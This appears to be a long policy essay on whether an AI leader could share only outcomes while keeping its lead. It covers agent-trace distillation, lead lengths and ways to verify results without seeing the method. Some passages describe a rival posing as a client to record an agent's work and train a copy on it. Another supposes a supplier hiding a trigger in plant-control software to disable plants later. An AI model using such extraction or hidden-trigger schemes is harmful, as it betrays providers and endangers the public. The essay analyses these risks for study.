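Many prospective recipients wanted more than the result. In 1969, forty governments gave their views on a planned service for peaceful nuclear explosions for the United Nations report *Establishment, within the Framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Brazil insisted that a country should be able to use the service and still make its own nuclear explosives. Chile complained of the nuclear powers' "paternalism". Iran accepted that suppliers would keep the devices but wanted access to the scientific by-products of each explosion. France, which had nuclear weapons, wanted international control of every project, arguing that only this could guarantee that no militarily useful knowledge changed hands. It's hard to see how one service could have satisfied both France and Iran.

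No explosion took place, so the scheme provides no evidence about whether its secrecy rules would have worked. The rules do give an idea of how much effort secrecy takes, since a single canister needed guarding day and night. A nuclear explosive is also easier to protect because it destroys itself in use, whereas the surgical robot is still intact after an operation and somebody has to guard it until it gets home.

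### Watching an AI agent at work

A nuclear explosive would have exploded underground, out of sight, but an AI agent that repairs a network works on the client's own machines, which can record every command it gives and what is on the screen at the time. A rival could pose as an ordinary client, collect these records, and train its own model on them.

Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, measured how much a model can learn from such records. The teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, attempted 3,000 everyday tasks on private copies of six websites, including a forum, an online shop and a map service. A second copy of the model judged which attempts had succeeded, and the researchers kept 2,322 of them, averaging seven steps each. The record of each step included what the teacher saw, its written reasoning and its action. The researchers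 then trained a student, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen, on these records and tested it on 381 new tasks that people had written.

| What the student trained on | Recorded attempts | Test tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 31.0 |
| Successful attempts, actions only | 2,322 | 33.6 |
| Successful attempts, actions and reasoning | 2,322 | 41.5 |
| A smaller set, actions and reasoning | 715 | 37.0 |
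| Successes and failures, actions and reasoning | 2,999 | 37.0 |

The teacher solved 51.2 per cent, so training on its actions and reasoning closed about half of the gap. Without the reasoning, the student solved only about ten more tasks than it had before training, a difference small enough to be chance. A client who sees an agent's actions but not its reasoning is in the same position, so the result is encouraging for a leader that hides its agent's reasoning.

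The student trained on actions alone may also have learned to act without thinking first, which would lower its score, so the result may understate how informative actions are. A rival could avoid this problem by having its own model write a plausible reason for each recorded action. Lù and Reddy suggest a version of this for future work, and the experiments with rebuilt reasoning traces described earlier give some reason to expect it to help.

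Clients also know whether the job succeeded, because they can see whether their network works again. In the study, the researchers needed a model to judge success. Removing the failed attempts raised the student's score from 37.0 to 41.5 per cent, even though it left fewer examples.

In one test task, the student had to find a particular order in the shop's administration pages. Before training, it used ten actions to open filters and browse fields, then gave the wrong order. After training on actions and reasoning, it clicked the right order on the front page and answered in two actions. Even a record of good work that leaves out the reasoning shows where a skilled worker looks first and what they ignore.

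People can learn in the same way. Suppose an engineer watches the agent deal with a network that keeps rejecting valid passwords. The agent first compares the clocks on two servers, then corrects one of them, and the passwords work. Without any explanation from the agent, the engineer can infer that servers may fail to recognise each other's users when their clocks differ, and she will check the clocks herself next time.

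Skills learned from one client's systems can carry over to others. The student model trained on both actions and reasoning improved from 33.3 to 51.5 per cent on ServiceNow, a business platform not among the six training sites. Lù and Reddy suggest that filling in forms and reading tables are much the same everywhere. But the tasks were short and the student model was small. When an agent rebuilds a damaged network over several days, it may take many steps that a rival's model could imitate but could not choose for itself in a new situation.

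The leader could prevent clients from watching the work by doing most of it on its own computers and returning only the repaired files. It would then need a copy of each client's data.

### What the provider learns about the client

Services also give the provider information about the client. Lù and Reddy cite this as one reason to want small models that run locally, since using the strongest models means sending data to somebody else's servers. An agent that repairs a network has to learn how the network is structured and where it is weak. A surgical robot needs the patient's scans and probably her medical history. To clean a river, the leader must find out what is in it, and so learns which factories upstream have been breaking the law.

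A supplier can learn just as much about a client by working on its land. The IAEA's rules for nuclear explosions required a description of how deep the device would be placed and how the ground would move. A supplier could hardly have predicted the ground's movement without detailed knowledge of the local rock. In a gas project, that knowledge would include the size and position of the client's reserves.

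A client buying a product can often keep this information to itself. A town can buy a water filter without telling the maker about its wells, although the filter may suit them less well. A client buying a service has less choice, because the provider needs the information to do the work, as when a surgeon examines a patient before operating.

The information could also extend the leader's lead. If a thousand hospitals each watch the robot perform 50 operations a year, each hospital has 50 cases to learn from, while the leader has 50,000 and can use them to train a better robot surgeon. *L* doesn't capture this because it measures only how much sooner a rival could reach a fixed target, not how much the leader improves.

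Iran raised a similar concern in its 1969 reply. It feared that the nuclear powers would use what they learned from peaceful explosions to build better weapons, and it suggested strict international control to prevent this. The United States later leaned towards banning peaceful explosions altogether, partly for the same reason.

Services are therefore least suitable between rivals. A government may accept a cancer drug from a hostile state after testing it, but it is unlikely to let that state's AI repair its military network. It could insist that the AI run on a computer in its own building with no outside connection. This would keep its data in the country, but it would also put the AI within reach of a rival with a strong interest in copying it.

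### When a service leaks less than a product

A buyer can study a product for as long as it likes, but a client can study a service only while the work is going on, or afterwards through whatever traces remain. A single job by the leader's own crew, with its own equipment and nobody watching, should therefore leak much less than a sale. Repetition reduces this advantage. If each job saves a rival a share *s* of the time it still needs, then after *n* jobs

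*L* = 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ

In the invented water filter example, selling one filter gave an *L* of 0.9 for a rival that wanted to copy it. Suppose the leader instead cleans wells itself and takes its filters home, and each job saves the rival only a thousandth of its remaining work on the copy (*s* = 0.001). *L* is then about 0.1 after 100 jobs and reaches 0.9 after about 2,300. If each job saves the rival a hundredth, *L* reaches 0.9 after about 230 jobs.

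This assumes that the same rival sees every job and learns something new each time. Similar jobs tend to reveal the same hints. In the web-agent study, increasing the number of recorded attempts from 1,430 to 2,322 raised the student's score by only 1.3 points. A rival would probably learn more from varied jobs. A single accident, such as leaving a filter behind in a well, could also reveal as much as a sale would.

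Local staff are a bigger problem for the leader. They see the work up close every day, so they learn the know-how that a finished product hides, and any of them can later take a job with a rival. If the leader makes its filters in the town with local workers, the service can even reveal more know-how than selling the filters would.

Equipment that stays on site is in effect a product on loan. The client can't legally take it apart but may have whole nights to try, and a hostile government could seize it. The leader can reduce the risk with seals, guards or remote control, all of which add to the price.

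Cost pushes the leader towards these arrangements. If 10,000 towns need their water treated every day, sending a crew and machines back and forth is much more expensive than leaving the machines in place and hiring people who live nearby. The easiest services to keep secret are therefore occasional ones, such as a one-off operation on a patient, or those the leader can perform entirely at home, such as analysing a blood sample sent by post.

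## Could a leader share outcomes only?

The table compares what a capable rival could learn from each of the four forms of help.

| Form | Content of the result | Method behind it | General ability | Proof of possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Fully | Hardly at all from a verdict, almost fully from an explanation | A lot, if the rival can ask many questions | Fully |
| Software | Fully if delivered, only its behaviour if hosted | Hardly at all, beyond hints in the source code | A little, through techniques that work elsewhere | Fully |
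| Physical goods | Fully, once someone takes them apart | Partly, through traces of manufacturing | Hardly at all, unless the product itself helps to build AI | Fully |
| Services | Fully, but often only clean water or good health | Not at all if nobody watches, a lot if local staff do the work | Hardly at all from one job, more from thousands of recorded ones | Fully |

The order in which the four forms leak varies by column, which is inconvenient for the leader. In the general ability column, the order runs roughly from answers, which leak most, to services, which leak least, because a rival can train a model on millions of replies but not on a clean river. In the content column, answers still leak most and services least, but delivered software and goods reveal about the same amount. The order doesn't hold in the method column, where an answer such as "This well is unsafe" reveals less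 about how the AI works than a treatment service that employs local people. The last column is the same for all four forms.

The entries will also change as rivals get better AI. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic used its strongest model to turn fixes to the Firefox browser into attacks. By October, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could do similar work. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, it produced working attacks against six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet reached users, at roughly $1,000 each.

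### The argument in five premises

The case that a leader could share only outcomes and still keep its lead has five premises:

1. Most of the benefits of advanced AI can be separated from the knowledge that produced them.
2. Finished outcomes leak less than the alternatives.
3. The leader can deliver outcomes at scale and fit them to local needs.
4. The leader would choose to do so.
5. Limiting leakage preserves the lead.

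The argument depends on all five premises. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about one in three. In practice, each is true to some degree, some much more than others.

### Benefits that consist in understanding

The first premise holds for much of what people want from AI. Patients want to be well and residents of a town want clean water, and they can have these without knowing how they were achieved. But some benefits consist in understanding, so a leader can't share them without sharing the knowledge.

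A student who receives a finished essay hasn't learned to write one. Informed consent to medical treatment also requires some knowledge, but less. Before a surgical robot operates, the patient should know what it will do, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are, but she doesn't need to know how the AI plans its cuts. A strict outcomes-only model would rule out even the explanation she needs. The leader could safely make an exception here, because a rival learns very little from hearing that one patient in 200 suffers nerve damage.

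Mathematics is harder to accommodate. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified these ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that the ideas will not be passed on if companies announce solutions faster than people can absorb them.

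The companies they criticised had at least published whole proofs. A leader that shared only outcomes might publish a list of conjectures marked true or false, which would be worth less to a mathematician than even a failed attempt at a proof. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who did not sign, describes such an attempt in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and started with the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 are 7, 19, 37 and 61 apart. Those gaps differ by 12, 18 and 24, which themselves differ by 6, or 3 × 2 × 1. He found that the same steps lead to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 for fourth powers, and so on for higher powers. He didn't prove the theorem, but he would not have found this pattern if someone had just told him that the theorem was true.

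Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two objections to the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". He notes that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they don't fully understand, and that GPS lets people without any expertise find their longitude, which was once a great scientific problem. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the purpose of mathematics, but he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming good at producing papers when universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number they publish.

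GPS is a good example of a finished outcome, and Nguyen's point is convincing for people who use mathematics as a tool. An aircraft designer mainly needs to know that a formula is right. The point is less convincing for mathematicians, who can look up the proof of a theorem they haven't digested when they need to. Nguyen has in mind machine-written proofs that a computer has checked, which a leader who shared only outcomes would withhold. Doğan objects to the mathematicians' record, but that objection doesn't change the value of understanding.

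The leader could still meet most of the demand for understanding, because most of what people want to learn is already known. For example, it could let a school use an older model to help teach fractions. Rivals that have already matched that model would gain little even from distilling its replies. The conflict arises only over new knowledge, such as a proof or a chemical process that only the leading AI has found. The first premise fails for that knowledge, and the people who lose most are researchers and students in the fields where the AI is furthest ahead.

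### Less leakage for the same benefit

The table supports the second premise for a leader that mainly wants to protect its AI. A rival gets the whole model from downloadable parameters and replies to train on from hosted access, but it gets neither from a cured patient. However, this compares single outputs, and people pass explanations on, so a leader may have to deliver a great many finished outcomes to do as much good as one explanation.

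Suppose that an explanation of how to clean a well would save a rival 30 per cent of the time it needs to reproduce the technique, so *L* is 0.3. Engineers pass the explanation on until 1,000 wells are clean. Suppose instead that the leader cleans all 1,000 wells itself, and each visit saves the rival a thousandth of its remaining work, as in the earlier example. If the rival learns from every visit, *L* passes 0.3 after about 360 wells and reaches 0.63 after 1,000, so the service leaks about twice as much as the explanation would have.

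In this example, the rival is trying to copy the cleaning technique. A rival trying to copy the leading AI itself would gain almost nothing from the explanation or the visits, although it would gain a lot from the open question-and-answer service that usually provides such explanations. The second premise is therefore fairly secure for the AI but unreliable for any particular technique the AI invents.

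### Scale and local knowledge

An explanation or a program costs almost nothing to copy, but goods and services need factories, machines and people. Weiser and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* (2015) that surgeons worldwide performed about 313 million operations in 2012. If one robot could do 1,000 a year, the leader would need more than 300,000 of them to do them all, and would have to maintain and guard every robot.

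The leader would also have to know what each place needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central authority can plan an economy well, because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which ships would otherwise sail half empty. In the town with polluted water, the engineer may know that one pump fails in frost and that farmers draw most of their water at night. If she doesn't think to mention this, a leader planning the treatment from far away may account for neither.

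*AI as Normal Technology*, a paper by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool, made by the patient-records company Epic, did well in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a warning was of little use. In 2022 Epic began recommending that hospitals train the tool on their own patients' data before relying on it. A leader that shared only outcomes would have to do that training itself, using the hospital's data.

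Hayek's essay also offers some support for sharing results without reasons. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users everywhere economise on it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. They can still respond sensibly because each of them decides what to do about the scarcity. A town that buys a filter is in the same position, since its engineer chooses where to fit it. If the town buys a service instead, the leader makes those choices and needs the engineer's knowledge to make them well. The leader therefore needs the most local knowledge when it provides services, which can also leave the least behind for a rival to study.

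A result can suit its surroundings and still help no one until people change how they work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will determine how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They also ask whether testing could be made faster, perhaps by doing more of it in computer simulations, and how regulators would have to change.

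Their argument partly supports a leader that shares only outcomes. If trials take six years however a drug was found, patients wait only slightly longer when the leader keeps its AI to itself. But the leader can't reorganise another country's hospitals or drug regulator. The people who can will probably do it better if they have used advanced AI themselves and know what it is good for.

The leader could reply that AI labour will fit the outcomes to each town. An agent might be assigned to each one to read the maintenance records, interview the engineer and watch the sensors through a winter. Hayek doubted that a planning office could ever gather so much detail, but he was thinking of an office staffed by people, and ten thousand agents working at once might manage it.

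This reply probably answers much of the objection about scale, at least for work that doesn't need machines on the spot. It is less certain that agents would fit things well. People can't always put what they know into words, and may not want to tell a foreign supplier. Fitting is also open-ended work, with no known right answer to check against. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents had written. But writing research papers is very different from fitting water pumps, and this evidence may soon be out of date because agents are improving fast. The remaining difficulty is that while an agent spends a winter in the town's systems, the town and anyone spying on it can watch how the agent works.

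### Why a leader might prefer to sell results

The fourth premise concerns the leader's motives, and some of the economics supports it. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. Buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. If the leader offers the town its cleaning method for $1 million, the town will want to know what the method is before it agrees. A leader that sells clean water avoids this problem, because the town can test the water and pay for it without learning anything about the method.

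But selling results is profitable only for a company that can produce and deliver them. David Teece's *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986) explained why inventors often earn less from their inventions than other companies do. If an invention is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the other things needed to make and support it, such as factories, distribution and repair services, which Teece called *complementary assets*. The British company EMI, better known for its records, invented the CT scanner and brought it to the American market in 1973. Hospitals needed training and maintenance, which established makers of medical equipment were better able to provide. EMI lost its leading position within six years and left the business within eight.

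In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece's theory to generative AI. They don't expect patents or secrecy to keep new companies out for long, but they expect control of complementary assets to. The assets they list include computing power, non-public training data and information gathered from users. An AI company that sold only outcomes would also need assets such as clinics, factories and repair crews. It could work with companies that already have them, but a partner that made its filters, for example, would learn know-how that the finished filters don't reveal.

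In July 2026 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz made a commercial case for withholding models in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. His advice depends on the size of the lead:

- A company far ahead of everyone should sell access to its model at a high price.
- If several companies are level, access becomes cheap, and the profit goes to those with the best products and the computing power to run them.
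- A company with a narrow lead, as he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and build products that competitors with older models can't match.

Kantrowitz considered this unlikely, if not unthinkable. It would probably "demolish" the companies' revenue from selling access through programming interfaces. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had rejected the idea that same week, saying he wanted to put the technology in everyone's hands and calling the concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing".

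Whether a leader would earn more by withholding its model depends on where its customers would go. Suppose that the leader earns $40 billion a year by selling access, and its customers use the model to make products that they sell for $120 billion. If the leader withdraws the model, the customers switch to a rival's slightly older one and keep 80 per cent of their sales. The leader can then win at most $24 billion of sales, which is less than the $40 billion it gave up. If competition had already cut its income from access to $10 billion, withdrawing the model could be profitable.

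Competition thus makes access less valuable to sell and gives customers alternatives. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see signs of both. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. They also report fears that models will become a commodity that earns sellers little profit.

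Even if Kantrowitz is right, his argument doesn't go as far as sharing only outcomes. The products he has in mind include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which responds to users' instructions with code and explanations that a rival can collect.

A leader might also withhold its model for reasons other than profit. The debate Mills reported over internal models is mainly about safety, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". But employees who knew about the unreleased models told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety. A state that owned the leading AI would need income from it less and have stronger reasons for secrecy. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a state, or for a company that its government compels. A company that must answer to shareholders and whose competitors keep selling access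 has much less reason to choose this policy.

### How short leads are now

Withholding a model is worthwhile only if releasing it would shorten the leader's lead. The best public measurements compare closed models, which their owners host, with open-weight ones. For a given open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first public closed model that scored at least as high on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

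Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's index of general capability showed an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. The lag is greater in cybersecurity. Barry estimated in October that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). According to FutureSearch, an American government evaluation put the same DeepSeek model eight months behind, so the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests.

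The way researchers measure the lag can make it look shorter than it is. *How far behind are open models?* divides the scores on each test into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed and the first open model to reach each step. It leaves out steps that no open model has reached yet, and some of those will turn out to have the longest delays.

None of these figures measures the leader's lead as defined here. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap longer. But the nearest rival may be another closed laboratory, which would make the lead shorter. Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs of VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, so neither can have been far ahead in that field. The figures also come from a period when the leading companies sold access to their models,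 so they can't show how long the lag would have been if the companies had sold only outcomes.

### Closing one channel among several

Rivals can also catch up without using the leader's outputs. They make their own discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. They hire people, and employees who leave can start rivals, as former OpenAI employees did in 2021 when they founded Anthropic, now among OpenAI's closest competitors. Some rivals may also benefit from theft. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI hardware and software while secretly working with two Chinese companies.

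Nobody has a good estimate of how much each channel contributes, but an invented example shows why it matters. A rival working alone would need 24 months to match the leading AI. Help from four other sources doubles the rival's pace, which cuts the lead to 12 months.

| What moves the rival forward | Months of work per month | Lead if the leader closes this channel alone |
|---|---|---|
| Its own research | 1.0 | The leader can't close it |
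| Published research | 0.4 | 15.0 months |
| People hired from the leader | 0.3 | 14.1 months |
| Theft | 0.2 | 13.3 months |
| The leader's outputs | 0.1 | 12.6 months |

If the leader stops all leakage through its outputs, the rival still makes 1.9 months' progress per month, so it needs about 12.6 months to make 24 months' progress, and the leader gains only 19 days. The leader would gain less if the rival responded by spending more on theft or recruitment, or if the leader's secrecy persuaded other states to build their own AI rather than rely on the leader's.

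Closing off outputs extends a leader's lead more if it has already closed the other channels. If the rival can draw only on its own research and the leader's outputs, the lead is 21.8 months, and closing off the outputs raises it to 24. A leader with poor security would therefore do better to protect its computers before it stops answering customers' questions.

The result also depends heavily on the 0.1 in the last row. If outputs contributed a full month's work per month and the other rows were unchanged, the lead would start at 24 ÷ 2.9, or about 8.3 months, and closing that channel would lengthen it to 12.6 months. Anthropic's claim that Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation implies a high figure, while those who think distillation matters less would choose a low one. The published lags can't show which figure is right, because they measure the combined effect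 of every channel.

Sharing only outcomes could also slow the leader. Income from selling access pays for chips and researchers, and Azoulay and colleagues count what a company learns from its users among the assets that improve its model. Services would bring in some of this information, but from fewer people and on a narrower range of tasks. In the example, a leader that gained 19 days by withholding its model but lost a month of progress for lack of money would end up with a shorter lead than before.

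## Checking results when the method is secret

A leader that shares only outcomes asks recipients to accept them without seeing how it produced them. How much recipients can check depends on the outcome. In *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished qualities that buyers can check before they pay, such as the style of a dress, from those they discover only through use, such as the taste of tinned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, added *credence goods*, whose quality the buyer may never learn. In their example, a patient whose appendix has been removed feels the same whether or not it was diseased, so he can't tell whether he needed the operation.

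One product can have all three kinds of quality. The engineer in the town with polluted water can measure a filter before she buys it, and test the water for arsenic once the filter is running. But if the filter lets through another substance that nobody tests for, people may fall ill decades later and never connect it to the water.

Secrecy turns more qualities into credence qualities, because people who don't know how something works don't know how it is likely to fail. If the engineer knows that the filter contains iron oxide, she can find out that the grains eventually fill up with arsenic and let the rest through, so she will test more often as the filter ages. Otherwise she might test for a month, find clean water each time, and stop.

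Darby and Karni blamed much of the fraud in repair trades on firms that both diagnose the fault and sell the repair. An AI leader would often do both. The town can protect itself by paying an independent laboratory to test the water for arsenic before and after treatment. This works because testing for arsenic is much easier than removing it.

### Results that a computer can check

Mathematics has an unusually good way to check results. For example, OpenAI's machine-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP states the theorem and the steps of its proof in a formal language. The checking program accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or earlier steps. Anyone who trusts the program can accept the theorem without understanding the argument or trusting OpenAI. The proof doesn't show how the model found the argument.

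A computer can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose a file is meant to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but its definition of "prime" mistakenly includes every odd number. The statement is then trivial, because 100 is 1 + 99, and the proof will pass the computer's check. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that human experts often have to check how someone has formulated a theorem. That is much less to read than the whole proof.

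Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the two cryptographic attacks Green was writing about, which Anthropic found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme. It runs in a few hours against a reduced version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. The other only speeds up an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Nobody can confirm the speed-up just by running the attack, so outsiders need a proof and experts to read it.

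Anthropic published both methods, but it could have demonstrated the attack on HAWK while keeping the method secret. Outsiders could have created key pairs for the reduced scheme, sent Anthropic the public keys, and asked it to sign messages of their choice. Valid signatures would have been convincing evidence that the attack worked. The same applies to any problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find, such as factoring a large number.

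### Trials

A clinical trial can test what a treatment does without a theory of why it works. Doctors have often relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but the pharmacologist John Vane did not explain its main effect until 1971.

Suppose 3,000 patients take the leader's new pill and none of them suffers a particular serious harm. If the true rate of that harm is *p*, the chance that all 3,000 escape it is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5 per cent when

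*p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/3,000 ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000

The trial shows with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, because at any higher rate at least 95 per cent of such trials would have found a case. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, because when *n* patients come to no harm, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*.

A rate below that limit can still hurt many people if 10 million take the pill:

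| True rate of harm | Chance that 3,000 patients all escape it | People harmed among 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 100 |

The rule also assumes that doctors would recognise the harm when they saw it. If the pill causes a few extra heart attacks among people who often have them anyway, doctors can detect this only by comparing treated and untreated patients, which may require a much larger trial.

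A trial can't detect harm that appears after it ends. From about 1940, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriages. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues linked the drug to a rare vaginal cancer in the women's daughters, who were by then in their teens or early twenties. Later estimates put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters. A study that ended at birth would have missed these cancers no matter how many women took part.

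Deliberate harm is even harder to find this way. The rule of three assumes that each patient's outcome is independent and that the probability of harm stays the same after the trial. If the leader had hidden a trigger in the program that runs the town's treatment plant, it wouldn't use the trigger during the trial, and could later disable every plant using the program on the same day. Years without an incident would therefore provide almost no evidence about that risk.

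A pill is safer in this respect because it has no clock or receiver, and a chemist can confirm what is in it. The leader could still, in theory, design a molecule that is harmful only when combined with a food that few of the trial's patients ate. Aspirin's makers could not have planned this, because they didn't know how aspirin worked either. When a supplier understands a drug much better than the regulator does, a clean trial is weaker evidence of safety than it was for aspirin.

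### Zero-knowledge proofs

A map puzzle shows how a zero-knowledge proof, like the one Google published for its quantum circuit, can convince somebody that a claim is true without revealing why. Suppose the leader claims it can colour a certain map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. The town's engineer wants to be sure, but the leader doesn't want to show her the colouring.

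1. Out of her sight, the leader swaps the colours at random (all the red countries become blue, for example), colours the map and covers every country.
2. The engineer chooses a border.
3. The leader uncovers the two countries on either side, which must have different colours.
4. They start again with a new random swap.

If the leader is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, the engineer has at least a 1 per cent chance of finding it in each round, so a liar's chance of going undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. She learns nothing about the colouring, because each round she sees only two different colours picked at random.

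This also works for problems other than maps, because mathematicians can translate many other statements into map puzzles of this kind. Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that a zero-knowledge proof can be developed for any verifiable proof. In principle, a leader could therefore convince people that it has a valid, computer-checked proof of a theorem without showing them any of the proof.

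Google's version doesn't require the prover and checker to exchange messages. Its program derives the nine thousand or so test inputs from the secret circuit, so nobody can pick easy ones. By the rule of three, nine thousand tests without a failure put the error rate below about 1 in 3,000. But that assumes a single attempt, and a cheat could change an unimportant detail of the circuit, get new inputs and try again. A circuit that is wrong on 1 input in 1,000 would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, while one that is wrong on 1 input in 100 would pass less than once in 10³⁹. A small undetected error rate does no harm here, because the attack only needs a circuit that works on most inputs.

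The software turned out to be a bigger problem than the mathematics. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits, a security company, forged a proof that Google's original checker accepted. The forgery appeared to show a circuit that needed no Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive, while Google's own circuits needed more than two million. It exploited programming errors, which Google then fixed, and Google's scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits found the errors because Google had published the checking program and explained it well. The company concluded that zero-knowledge proofs "redistribute" trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, rather than removing the need for it.

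Once Schrottenloher had published his matching circuit, people could test it themselves and no longer had to rely on the checker.

ZKProof, a project to standardise zero-knowledge proofs, describes them as a way to prove mathematical statements, but most of what a town or a patient wants to know is not mathematical. A leader could use such a proof to show that a secret table of trial results contains no deaths, but not that the table matches what happened to the patients. The leader also couldn't prove that a filter removes arsenic, that a surgical robot is sterile, or that the leader has deleted its copy of a client's data.

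Google's disclosure had the same limit. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* also estimates that a machine with fewer than half a million physical qubits could break a key in about nine minutes. The proof doesn't cover that estimate, which depends on assumptions about hardware nobody has yet built at that scale.

Zero-knowledge techniques may help customers verify which model they are getting, a credence quality of AI services. A customer who pays for the leader's strongest model can't reliably tell from a reply whether a cheaper model wrote it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a particular model and then prove that each response came from it. FlashProve is still a prototype, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype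 for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. The proof doesn't show that the reply is correct.

### Inspectors

An inspector can study the method for everyone else and publish only a verdict. Drug regulators do this when they examine a secret manufacturing process. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, an inspection can cover physical things such as factories and robots. But the leader has to reveal the method to the inspector, and the public has to trust the inspector's competence and motives.

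The history of the Data Encryption Standard shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge an inspector. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s with advice from the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones. The cipher's tables of numbers were public, but the reasons for choosing them were secret, and critics suspected a hidden weakness. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it.

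The other episode, which ended badly, began in 2006, when the American standards agency, NIST, approved a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. It used unexplained constants that came from the NSA. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose the constants could also have kept a secret number for predicting the output. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden strengthened the suspicion that the NSA held such a number. In both episodes users started with a published design, some unexplained numbers and an official assurance, and it took years to learn which assurance was sound.

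### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

Two announcements in the same week allow a comparison between open and secret results. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new quantum-resistant standards. One described new ways for a quantum computer to attack those standards, and the other three supported their security. Rumours had been building for two weeks, including false claims that the widely used RSA system had been broken. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that by the next day cryptographers could say there was no immediate threat. The attack would need many times more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

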